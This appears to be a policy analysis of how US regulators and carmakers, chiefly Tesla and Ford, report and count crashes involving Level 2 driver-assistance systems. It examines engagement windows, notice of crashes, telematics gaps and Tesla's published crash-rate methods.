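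William Kenton Marsh, chief executive of Robo Shepherd, proposed instead to keep the 30 seconds but add a test of cause, in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026). A crash would count only if the system contributed to it, failed to prevent it or could have mitigated it. This would address the objection about irrelevant crashes by removing cases such as a stationary car struck from behind. But the manufacturer would have to make the judgement within days of hearing about the crash, and it would have a clear interest in the answer. "Failed to prevent" is also so broad that a strict reader could apply it to nearly any crash. In 2021, NHTSA turned down a similar idea from an industry association, which wanted companies to be able to label crashes as not preventable and the agency to leave those crashes out of its published totals.

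Unlike some others who wanted changes, Consumer Reports did not ask for a longer or shorter window. It concentrated on redacted crash descriptions and on manufacturers that never hear about crashes.

NHTSA kept the 30-second window. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it replied that 30 seconds "remains an appropriate threshold" because of handoff time and possible mode confusion. It added that a significant change could make new reports hard to compare with those filed under earlier versions of the order.

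The second argument is weaker. NHTSA had already interrupted the data series in June 2025, when it dropped the tow-away trigger for Level 2 crashes. Another change a year or two later would make trends even harder to read. That is a reason to time a change carefully, but it does little to show which window is right. The argument from handoffs and mode confusion is stronger, though NHTSA cited no studies for it and did not estimate how many crashes a five-second rule would exclude.

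The agency said it would consider the window again when it turns the order into a regulation, and that it would welcome more data and research. Manufacturers can best supply the missing figure. Those with detailed logs could count how many of their reported crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after the system disengaged, and how many of those began with a bad handover.

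## How a manufacturer learns of a crash

A company can apply the 30-second test only to crashes it knows about, and its reporting deadline runs from the day it has notice, however long ago the crash happened. In 2024 Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash about a month after it happened and reported it then, as the order required. Carmakers learn of crashes in very different ways, so report counts alone are a poor measure of how often each company's cars crash.

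### What counts as notice

Under NHTSA's definition, a company has notice when it receives information about an actual or alleged crash, in any form and from any source inside or outside the company. The order's examples include data from the car, test reports, news stories, customers' claims and lawsuits. If a driver phones Tesla and says his car hit a tree on Autopilot and an ambulance took him to hospital, Tesla has notice of a reportable crash, even if it has not checked his account and suspects Autopilot was off.

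NHTSA relies on allegations because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. In 2026 it rejected commenters' requests for independent verification, saying this would delay the information. As a result, some reports cover crashes that turn out not to be reportable. In December 2025 NHTSA's website showed 31 Level 2 reports from Ford, while its data files held 35. The NTSB thinks the agency had probably decided that some of the 35 weren't reportable, for example because the system was off.

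Another company's report of a crash doesn't normally count as notice, because NHTSA no longer wants duplicate reports. If a company later learns of the same crash some other way, its reporting deadline is counted from then.

The definition is broad, but it covers only information that a company has received. The order doesn't require cars to send crash data to their manufacturer. One company can therefore report nearly all its Level 2 crashes and another only a few, even though both comply fully.

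### The channels and their gaps

| Channel | Crashes it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Telematics, the data a car sends by wireless | Crashes with no airbag deployment, no mobile signal or a broken antenna; all crashes of cars that send no crash data |
| Customers' complaints and claims | Crashes whose driver died, didn't mention the system, or dealt only with an outside insurer |
| Police | Most crashes, unless officers need the manufacturer's help with data |
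| Press and social media | Crashes without a death or anything unusual; stories that don't mention the system |
| Lawsuits | Minor crashes; serious ones may take months or years to reach court |

Telematics was the source for about 74 percent of Level 2 crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, according to the NTSB. Complaints and claims supplied about 12 percent, while the press, police, field reports and testing each supplied less than 3 percent. But Tesla filed 95 percent of the telematics reports. When NHTSA asked other makers of Level 2 systems how they learned of crashes, most said they relied mainly on customer claims.

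The mix of sources can be very different for a particular fault. In a letter to Tesla about FSD running red lights and breaking other traffic rules, NHTSA counted 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 General Order reports that might be relevant. Many such violations end without a crash, so the order doesn't cover them.

### What event data recorders store

Telematics can alert a manufacturer to a crash. An event data recorder keeps its data in the car until someone extracts them, so it only helps a company or an investigator examine a crash they already know about.

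Federal rules don't require cars to have an event data recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of 2021 passenger models had one. A car that has one must store certain measurements, such as its speed. In December 2024 NHTSA raised the amount of data required from before a crash from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

Neither version requires the recorder to store whether a Level 2 system was on. The longer recording will help investigators see how a car moved after a driver took over, but they won't be able to tell when the takeover happened unless the manufacturer chooses to record that too. The longer recording also covers ten seconds less than the General Order's engagement window. NHTSA had planned to consider adding data on partial automation, but dropped the plan from its regulatory agenda in 2025.

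The European Union requires recorders to store more data. According to the NTSB, they must store the state of a car's safety and accident-avoidance systems over the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. It doesn't mention partial automation, but it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering. Their recorded states together show whether a Level 2 system was on.

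### Two fatal BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB report on the Texas crash also covers one that happened eight days later, on 3 March 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

Both Ford drivers told police at the scene that the car had been driving itself, one naming BlueCruise and the other calling it "auto drive" mode. The General Order does not require police to pass this on. Ford learned of the Texas crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators contacted it for details. Police had been unable to get information about the system.

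Ford received data from both cars through two telematics programmes it had set up to evaluate BlueCruise. The first recorded speed, location, BlueCruise status and other measurements once a second on mapped highways, and sent them periodically over a mobile or Wi-Fi network. Ford received about ten minutes of data from the Texas car, ending five and a half minutes before the crash, but nothing from the Philadelphia car for the trip on which it crashed.

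The second programme covered a limited, random selection of cars, which sent a few values whenever the driver-monitoring system changed state, for example when it warned a driver to look at the road. Both cars were in it. Their last messages came six seconds before the Texas crash and 23 seconds before the Philadelphia one. Neither programme reported airbag deployment, so Ford had evidence that both drivers had been using BlueCruise, but not that they had then crashed.

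The cars also had 911 Assist, which calls the emergency services through the driver's phone after a crash. It made no call in Texas, probably because nobody had switched it on. In Philadelphia it worked, and Ford received crash data, but the data didn't show whether BlueCruise was active. Ford's systems separately held the two facts it needed, that a Level 2 system was active and that there had been a serious crash.

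The recorders inside the cars captured only some of the data. The main BlueCruise module in the Texas car stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights still flashing. The Philadelphia module stored only two seconds of data from before the impact. Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read some of the data. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's help neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

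### How Ford usually finds out

At least 92 percent of the incidents that Ford checks reach it through American Road Services Company, its insurance service. Ford also looks through NHTSA's complaints database, the press, social media and its own telematics. About 8 to 14 percent of incidents need further investigation, and in most of the rest BlueCruise wasn't in use.

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB sorted them by how Ford had learned of the crash:

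| Source | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or representative | 7 | 9 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's social media search | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Telematics may account for some of the 11 reports with no known source, but none of the other 24 is a clear case of it alerting Ford to an ordinary customer's crash. Two of the 24 list telematics as a source. One involved a car in which Ford was testing a system still in development, and in the other, according to its description, the driver reported the crash. The NTSB concluded that the federal record probably doesn't show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

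### Gaps in Tesla's data

Tesla's telematics detect far more crashes than Ford's but still miss some. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it wrote that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. A car can send its data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash hasn't damaged the antenna. Tesla also received data mostly for crashes in which an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the pedestrian-protection hood deployed.

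That leaves out many crashes. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18 percent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. Most of the other 82 percent were probably too minor for the General Order, so that figure is not an estimate of the share of reportable crashes that Tesla missed. But some crashes are reportable even if no airbag deploys, such as when a car hits a cyclist at low speed, and the car may then send Tesla nothing.

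NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed, and therefore considered the actual Autopilot crash rate uncertain. Tesla gets the mileage for its crash rates from the same telematics. If a severe crash destroys the antenna, Tesla may miss the crash but still count most of the miles the car drove before it.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

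In October, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of about 120 reports. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash and requested a history of system outages that might have affected reporting. It also mentioned two possible causes of the reporting delays: communication modules in some cars might have failed to send data as designed, and Tesla had discovered that it wasn't using some of its older data to look for reportable crashes.

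The two causes could have different legal consequences. If a car never sent its data and nobody else contacted Tesla, Tesla had no notice and its deadline hadn't started. If the data reached Tesla's servers but no program or employee looked at them, the case against Tesla is stronger, because the definition of notice covers information a company received in any form, including from internal sources. Tesla could reply that raw data aren't notice until someone can recognise a crash in them. NHTSA's questions are relevant here because it asked both when Tesla had notice and, for some reports, when the first employee heard of the crash.

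NHTSA also asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telematics data don't support. Under the order, an allegation is enough to require a report, so a company can't wait for its own data to confirm the claim. The agency then asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people. According to *The Independent*, Tesla had blamed that crash on a drunk driver.

Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result or fined Tesla over the reports since then. At the full daily rate, fines for 120 reports would reach the $139 million maximum if each report were about six weeks late. Without a result, there is no public estimate of how many crashes Tesla still hadn't reported.

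### The comma.ai crashes

In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 of comma.ai's add-on driving devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency had gathered the cases from General Order reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police.

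In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 with a comma.ai device hit an empty police car that had its emergency lights on, killing two people in the Toyota's back seat. Louisiana police had already published details of what appears to be this crash, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. The Toyota was running a version of comma.ai's software that outsiders had modified.

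Add-on devices make each channel less reliable. A police officer at the scene of a Toyota crash may not know that another company's device was steering, and a relative who complains may go to Toyota. Outsiders also modify the software, so comma.ai has to find out what software was running before it can describe the crash properly. Because only 30,000 devices are on the road, missing a single fatal crash would matter much more for comma.ai than for a large carmaker.

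NHTSA listed five report numbers in its investigation, but Lambert found only four of them in the public data. The agency may not have published the fifth yet.

### Why connected cars can look worse

Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 systems each cover 500 million miles in a year and each have 200 reportable crashes. The first company learns of 180 of them through telematics. The second relies on customers and learns of 40. Dividing miles by reports gives one crash per 2.8 million miles for the first company and one per 12.5 million for the second, which makes the second look 4.5 times as safe. If the second system had 400 crashes and its maker still learned of one in five, the maker would have 80 reports, and its system would still look more than twice as safe as the first.

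Tesla filed about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports up to December 2025, and some of that share must come from learning of crashes through telematics. The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Of Tesla's 2,439 reports, 83 percent came from telematics, which leaves about 415 from other sources. The other companies filed roughly 430 reports, about 320 of them from sources other than telematics. If there had been no telematics and nobody had reported those crashes in any other way, Tesla's share would have been about 56 percent.

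The true effect is probably smaller, since many of Tesla's customers would have complained about the same crashes. The check also doesn't show that Tesla's system is as safe as others. Tesla drivers may use Level 2 more often, and the system may perform worse. NHTSA wrote that telematics didn't fully account for the difference between Tesla's crash reports and those of its rivals. The agency based its finding that Autopilot was defective on how the crashes happened, including how long the hazard had been visible, so the finding would stand even if Tesla had the same number of reports as other manufacturers.

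The number of Level 2 cars on the road also suggests that crashes are underreported at other carmakers. Among 2023 models from carmakers that account for about 80 percent of the US fleet, excluding Tesla, 54 percent had lane centring, which in practice means they also had adaptive cruise control and could run at Level 2. Yet most carmakers in the federal record had filed fewer than 32 reports in four and a half years.

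### Proposals to widen the duty

In 2025 Consumer Reports complained, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, that the amended order didn't meaningfully address underreporting. In later comments, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a manufacturer could avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, while still using data from the same cars to develop its products. It cited Ford's two crashes, and proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance be required to identify and report crashes.

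NHTSA kept its definition, replying that notice covers information from "any" source in "any" form and isn't limited to telematics. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about information that companies never receive. NHTSA's better argument is that it checks police reports, news and owners' complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Those checks are most likely to find fatal or unusual crashes, and much less likely to find an airbag deployment on a quiet road.

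The duty in Consumer Reports' proposal depends on technical ability, so it would fall hardest on companies whose cars are already connected, and a company could reduce it by building cars that send less data. It would also be hard to say how much a company must do with a signal that wasn't designed to detect crashes, such as Ford's driver-monitoring messages.

The NTSB's approach would avoid much of this by setting the same requirement for every manufacturer. In recommendations H-26-2 and H-26-3, it asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes by telematics, and to require event data recorders to store information about those systems. The recorders would have to show whether the system was available and engaged, whether an attempt to switch it on had been rejected, what alerts the driver received and whether anything had failed. These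 records would settle many disputes about the engagement window, including disputes over unsuccessful attempts to switch a system on.

Much of the equipment already exists. Sixteen carmakers offered free automatic crash notification on at least some 2024 models in the United States, and the European Union has required it since 2018. Adding Level 2 status to the message could also reduce the work the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains about, because companies would have fewer crashes to check by hand. The requirement would apply only to new cars, though. For the millions of Level 2 cars already on the road, manufacturers would still depend on whatever data the cars send now, or on someone contacting them.

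## How Tesla and other manufacturers count crashes

Tesla has published a crash rate since 2018, using crash and mileage data that its cars send to the company. It sets its own counting rules and has changed them several times, once retroactively for every past quarter. General Motors uses a different rule for the safety claim it makes about its Level 2 system, and most other carmakers seem to publish no crash rate.

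### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla takes its definition of a collision from 49 C.F.R. § 563.5, part of the federal rule on event data recorders. An event counts if it deploys a single-use restraint, such as an airbag, or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. On its European dashboard, Tesla calls a collision major if such a restraint deploys and minor if only the speed threshold is met.

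The change in speed depends on what the car hits. A car that runs into a parked car of the same weight at 10 mph loses about 5 mph, which is at the threshold. A two-tonne car that hits a cyclist at 30 mph loses little more than 1 mph. Tesla leaves that crash out of its rate unless a restraint deploys, even if the cyclist dies. The crash still meets a trigger in the General Order. Tesla acknowledges on its FSD safety page that federal records of fatal crashes include some with no deployment and some that are difficult to detect.

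Tesla doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. According to Koopman, the company says a car's automatic crash message doesn't show whether anyone died. He replies that Tesla could at least count the lawsuits it receives, or take a sample from its own insurance business. Koopman does approve of Tesla's rule of counting crashes regardless of who was to blame. The rule matters because Tesla wrote in its impact report for 2020 that another vehicle had hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35 percent of Autopilot crashes.

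According to the same 2020 report, Tesla counted every crash in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which covered nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. The rule for major collisions therefore dates from 2020 or earlier, although TechCrunch wrote in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* that Tesla first defined its terms in November 2025. The minor category and the reference to federal regulations do seem to date from then.

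### The five-second rule

Tesla counts a collision as one with FSD engaged if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The company says on the dashboard that the five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, and also captures crashes in which the system aborts shortly before impact. In 2020 it said it applied the same rule to Autopilot to keep its statistics "conservative".

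Counting crashes that happen within five seconds after FSD disengages is more conservative than counting only those in which it is active at impact. Driver reaction time doesn't explain the window as well. If a driver takes two seconds to notice a stopped van and brake, FSD keeps driving until she brakes, so her reaction time has already passed when it disengages. The window has to cover the time between the takeover and the impact, which depends on the car's speed and how bad a position the system has left it in.

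Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and thinks a window like NHTSA's 30 seconds would probably reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed. The objection applies mainly to mode confusion and to disengagements by the system itself, because FSD stays on while a driver is merely slow to intervene.

In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's window. They correctly argued in their letter that dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to disengage "moments before" a collision (Senator Markey's office, 2026), but Tesla's rule already counts most last-moment takeovers.

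Tesla applies the same cutoff to insurance. Version 3.0 of its *Safety Score*, a number from 0 to 100 that can affect a customer's premium, still excludes the five seconds after a driver-assistance feature ends, so a driver who brakes hard just after taking over from FSD loses no points for it. This is consistent with Tesla's crash statistics, which also attribute those five seconds to the system.

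Tesla's insurance score also favors FSD by giving every mile driven on it a score of 100, so a driver who scores 80 for manual driving and uses FSD for half her miles gets 90 overall. A manual driver with none of the listed bad habits would score 100, for which Tesla's formula predicts 0.33 collisions per million miles, or about one per 3 million.

### Which miles and which roads

Tesla's cars record how many miles they drive in each mode, so the company doesn't have to estimate its mileage from surveys, as the federal government does for the country as a whole. On the dashboard it sorts North American driving into three groups:

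- FSD on cars with Hardware 4, its newer driving computer;
- manual driving in cars with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking;
- manual driving in cars without those features.

The third group includes only early Model S and Model X cars that never had the features, not newer cars whose owners have switched them off. The early cars drove about 161 million miles in the dashboard's 2025 data, or 0.6 percent of all manual miles. Tesla doesn't record minor collisions for them, so it can compare the three groups only on major ones.

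Autopilot driving doesn't appear to fall into any of the three groups. Tesla's public FSD page, unlike the dashboard, covers more than Hardware 4, but it also leaves out Autopilot. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla counted FSD and Autopilot together until November 2025.

Tesla also divides its statistics by road type. The FSD page separates highways from all other roads, using map data, the number of lanes and whether the road has controlled access. Koopman finds this too vague, because a state highway with driveways and crossroads can have five or more times the fatality rate of an interstate, and readers can't tell which category it falls into. The dashboard uses four road classes, which Tesla aligned with federal definitions. The figures below cover January to October 2025, and the last row totals the four classes.

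| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions on FSD | Miles per major collision, FSD | Miles per major collision, manual with active safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 142 | 8.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 29 | 6.9 million | 2.2 million |
| Urban collector (busier local roads) | 22% | 33% | 162 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
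| Local access | 4% | 11% | 49 | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 382 | 5.0 million | 2.0 million |

Collision rates differ more between types of road than between FSD and manual driving. FSD has major collisions five times as often per mile on local streets as on highways, and a manually driven Tesla on a highway has fewer per mile than FSD on a local street. Drivers use FSD more on highways, so combining the road types makes FSD look better. Its miles per collision are 2.5 times the manual figure overall, but only 1.7 to 2.0 times on three of the four types of road.

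These counts have had more outside scrutiny than Tesla's other figures. Tesla froze the data in October 2025 and spent several months auditing them with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, checking which mode each crash belonged to and removing duplicates. By contrast, Reuters found that Tesla seeks no peer review of its public safety statistics and keeps the underlying crash data secret.

The audited figures imply about 1,150 minor collisions on FSD in ten months, or one per 1.7 million miles. In November 2025, Tesla's public page gave a rate of about one per 986,000 miles, as TechCrunch reported. The rates for major collisions are almost identical in the two sources, so the gap in minor collisions is hard to explain. Hardware 4 cars may have fewer minor collisions, or Tesla may count them differently.

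### The latest figures

Tesla updates the FSD page every quarter with figures for the previous twelve months. The page first showed 715 major collisions over more than 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one per 5,109,476 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). In February 2026, Drive Tesla Canada reported 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

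The second set of figures has 115 more major collisions and 800 million more miles than the first. These differences don't give FSD's crash rate for the newest months, because the February figures also dropped the oldest three months of the earlier ones. A rolling year evens out the seasons, but it also makes a recent rise in crashes look smaller. If FSD crashed twice as often in one quarter and drove the same distance in every quarter, the published crash rate would rise by only 25%.

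Tesla has published at least one later report, from October 2026. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, wrote in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company now claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. It also wrote that non-highway roads made up 42 percent of FSD miles in that report, up from 36 percent in November 2025. At the crash rates in the table above, that shift would lower the overall miles per major collision by about 6 percent, even if FSD drove as safely as before on each kind of road.

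Motorhead adds that miles per collision have been falling in Tesla's own reports. That decline is hard to reconcile with a higher multiple of the US average unless Tesla has also lowered its estimate for ordinary US driving. Tesla had lowered that estimate before, from about 699,000 miles per major collision in November 2025 to 660,000 in February 2026. The February result was 8.0 times the US average, but would have been 7.6 times under the November estimate.

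Tesla has also begun to publish results for European customers. For 10 April to 24 August 2026, EVwire reports a collision rate 4.1 times better than manual driving, over 102 million kilometres (63 million miles), and says Reuters verified the collision counts. In July the figure was 5.2 times, over 65 million kilometres. Such swings are unsurprising at this distance, because 63 million miles would produce only about a dozen major collisions at the North American rate.

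### From Autopilot to FSD

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash statistics in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. For years, each report gave little more than one figure for each kind of driving. There were three categories at first: Autopilot engaged, active safety features without Autopilot, and neither.

From the second quarter of 2021, Tesla used only two categories. It called the second "not using Autopilot technology (no Autosteer and active safety features)", which could mean driving without Autosteer but with active safety features, or driving without either. The change coincided with NHTSA's first General Order, in June 2021, but there is no evidence that one caused the other.

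| Quarter | Miles per crash with Autopilot | Miles per crash without Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.35 million | 1.92 million |
| Q1 2024 | 7.63 million | 955,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 million | 1.51 million |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 million | 993,000 |

Most of these figures come from *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025). Nedelea noted that the Autopilot result had worsened for a third quarter in a row. The last figure in the right-hand column is from Collision Repair Mag.

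Tesla published the FSD page in November 2025, after Waymo's co-chief executive had called for more data. The page counted FSD alone, without Autopilot, split highways from other roads, added minor collisions and went back to separating manual driving with active safety features from manual driving without them. The headline number for the system fell from 6.36 million miles per crash to 5.1 million, but the drop doesn't show whether the cars became less safe. Reuters pointed out that drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer, so including it had raised the average.

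The third-quarter 2025 report may have been the last to cover Autopilot. Reuters describes the November change as a revision of Tesla's method, which suggests that the FSD page replaced the old series. If the series has ended, Tesla no longer publishes a crash rate for the older cars that still have Autopilot.

### The revision of January 2023

Between 5 and 8 January 2023, Tesla replaced the crash rates for every past quarter on its website with new figures in two categories, "using Autopilot technology" and "not using Autopilot technology". Tesla said in a footnote that it made the change because it had found events in which no airbag or other active restraint had deployed, single events that it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicate mileage records.

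*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) measures how the revision changed Tesla's published crash rates. Goodall, a traffic researcher, has been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla, but his method is easy to repeat. He took the old figures from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, converted the old and revised figures into crashes per 100 million miles, and compared them quarter by quarter.

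The revisions lowered the Autopilot crash rate by an average of 3.6 percent across 14 quarters, with changes ranging from a fall of 10.8 percent to a rise of 12.7 percent. The reasons Tesla gave could explain changes in both directions, since removing false or duplicate crashes lowers the rate and removing false miles raises it. But the changes were uneven, and in all six quarters from April 2020 to September 2021 the revised rate was between 8 and 11 percent lower than the original.

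The figures for other driving changed much more. Before the revision, manually driven Teslas averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 69.7 without. The new category averages about 71 for the same 11 quarters, although it was supposed to combine the two and so should have fallen between them.

Goodall used the first quarter of 2020 to show what was wrong. The rates were 44.1 with active safety features and 64.1 without, and the combined rate was 61.3. The share of miles driven with the features must then have been:

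(64.1 − 61.3) ÷ (64.1 − 44.1) = 0.14, or 14 percent.

That would mean Teslas drove about six times as far without active safety features as with them. But automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive, and drivers have to use a menu to turn it off. In an earlier study of cars from several makers, researchers found that 93 percent of 659 front crash prevention systems were switched on. Tesla's figures for 2020 were also among its more consistent ones. In eight of the 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both of the rates it was meant to combine, which is impossible for any weighted average.

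The revision made Autopilot look much better relative to other driving. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8, about twice as many, for manual driving with active safety features. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6, nearly five times as many, for all other driving.

Goodall considered several explanations. Tesla might have counted driving as "with active safety features" only if every feature was on, but the features can't all be on at once, because one works only below 10 mph and another only between 40 and 90 mph. Tesla might have used some other classification, which outsiders can't check. Or it might have left out some of the data on driving with active safety features. Goodall leans towards missing data but draws no firm conclusion. He doesn't mention that the miles would have to be missing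 too, since leaving out only the crashes would have lowered the combined rate.

Tesla's newer data cast further doubt on the old category. In the dashboard's 2025 figures, cars with active safety features account for more than 99 percent of manual miles, and manual driving overall has one major collision per 2.0 million miles. The old series gave one crash per 993,000 miles without Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, about twice that rate. The periods differ, and the dashboard includes Canada, but neither seems likely to double the rate. The old series also varied too much between quarters. Teslas cover over 30 billion manual miles a year in the United States, so each quarter should include thousands of crashes, and chance alone would move the rate by only a percent or two. But miles per crash fell by a third between the first and third quarters of 2025.

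For years, Tesla compared Autopilot with a manual-driving crash rate that appears to have been about twice its cars' actual rate. The figures since November 2025 don't seem to have this problem, because Tesla now shows the two kinds of manual driving separately.

### General Motors, Ford and others

General Motors claims that drivers using Super Cruise have had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, according to Koopman. The distance is long enough to make the claim meaningful, since a system that crashed as often as FSD does on highways would have had about 80 major collisions. But Koopman notes that at-fault crashes are not all crashes. The claim excludes, for example, a Super Cruise car being struck from behind, which Tesla would count.

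It is also unclear whose fault the claim refers to. If Super Cruise fails to brake for a stopped truck while the driver is looking at a phone, a lawyer could blame the driver and an engineer could blame the system. As Koopman reports it, the claim specifies no engagement window or minimum severity, so nobody outside GM can turn it into a crash rate or compare it with Tesla's.

Ford may not have the data to calculate a crash rate like Tesla's, because its telematics programmes for BlueCruise didn't report airbag deployments. Goodall wrote in 2024 that Tesla's reports were the only national source of crash rates for Level 2 systems. If that is still true, the public record for BlueCruise consists mainly of Ford's few reports under the General Order, without the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

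Critics most often cite Waymo as a model, though its taxis use ADS rather than Level 2 systems. Reuters reported that Waymo compares specific kinds of crash, such as those with an airbag deployment or a serious injury, with those of human drivers in the same cities, and publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison is easier for Waymo in one respect, because no human driver chooses when to switch its system on.

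No US agency has required carmakers to follow Waymo's example. The two senators wrote that NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to validate their public safety statistics, and urged the agency to demand the data and methods behind them. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's claims, the agency referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

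## What the window and the severity threshold do to a crash rate

Counting Level 2 crashes requires one rule for whether the system was in use and another for how severe a crash must be. NHTSA and Tesla differ on both, so a crash can appear in one record, in both or in neither. The six invented crashes below each happen on a US public road in a Tesla with FSD, and nobody dies or goes to hospital.

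| Crash | NHTSA's General Order | Tesla's statistics |
|---|---|---|
| FSD drives into a stopped truck, and the Tesla's airbags fire | Reportable | Major collision on FSD |
| FSD hits a pedestrian at 10 mph; nothing deploys, and she walks away bruised | Reportable | Left out |
| The driver cancels FSD 12 seconds before hitting a van, and the Tesla's airbags fire | Reportable | Major collision in manual driving |
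| FSD sideswipes a pickup, and only the pickup's airbags fire | Reportable | Minor collision on FSD if the Tesla's speed changes by 5 mph or more; otherwise left out |
| The driver cancels FSD two seconds before hitting a parked car; the Tesla loses 6 mph, and nothing deploys | Not reportable | Minor collision on FSD |
| FSD brakes late and hits the car ahead; the Tesla's seat-belt pretensioners fire, but no airbag does | Not reportable | Major collision on FSD |

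NHTSA would receive four reports, and Tesla's headline rate for FSD would include two crashes. Only the stopped-truck crash would be in both. The last row shows that Tesla's rule can include a crash that the General Order leaves out. A pretensioner is a small explosive charge that tightens the seat belt and works only once, so Tesla classifies a collision that fires one as major. The corresponding criterion in the General Order is airbag deployment.

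The van crash matters most for a crash rate because Tesla moves it from one set of figures to the other, FSD or manual, while it leaves the pedestrian crash out of both.

### How the window moves the rate

For an engagement window of w seconds, the two crash rates are:

System rate = (crashes while engaged + crashes within w seconds of disengagement) ÷ miles driven with the system engaged

Manual rate = (all other crashes) ÷ miles driven manually

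Dividing the manual crash rate by the system's crash rate gives the number of times safer the system looks. A longer window lowers that number because it moves crashes from the manual count to the system's.

In this invented example, a fleet drives 1 billion miles with a Level 2 system engaged and 1 billion miles manually, and has 1,000 crashes. The system is engaged at impact in 150 of them. Another 30 happen within five seconds after the system disengages, and 20 happen between five and 30 seconds after. In the other 800, the system is not in use during the 30 seconds before impact.

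| Engagement window | System crashes | Manual crashes | System looks safer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (state at impact only) | 150 | 850 | 5.7 |
| 5 seconds | 180 | 820 | 4.6 |
| 30 seconds | 200 | 800 | 4.0 |

The cars, drivers and crashes are the same in every row. Adding a five-second window lowers the factor by 1.1, and extending the window to 30 seconds lowers it by about another 0.6.

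The result depends on how many crashes fall between five and 30 seconds. If there were 100 such crashes instead of 20, and 720 with no recent system use instead of 800, the first two rows would not change. But with a 30-second window, the system would have 280 crashes against 720 and would look only 2.6 times safer. Both fleets would have the same five-second result of 4.6, so someone who saw only that figure could not tell which fleet it came from.

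### Crashes that would have happened anyway

A long window makes the opposite error too, because people who have just switched a system off sometimes crash for unrelated reasons. The expected number of these coincidental crashes is:

Coincidental crashes = disengagements × miles driven in the window after each one × manual crash rate

Suppose drivers in the invented fleet disengage the system ten million times, or once every 100 miles. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the windows after those disengagements add up to 5 million miles. The manual rate is 800 crashes per 1,000 million miles, or one per 1.25 million, so about four crashes would happen in those windows even if the system had left every driver in perfect control. Counting those four as manual crashes changes the totals from 200 assisted and 800 manual to 196 and 804, and raises the factor from 4.0 to 4.1.

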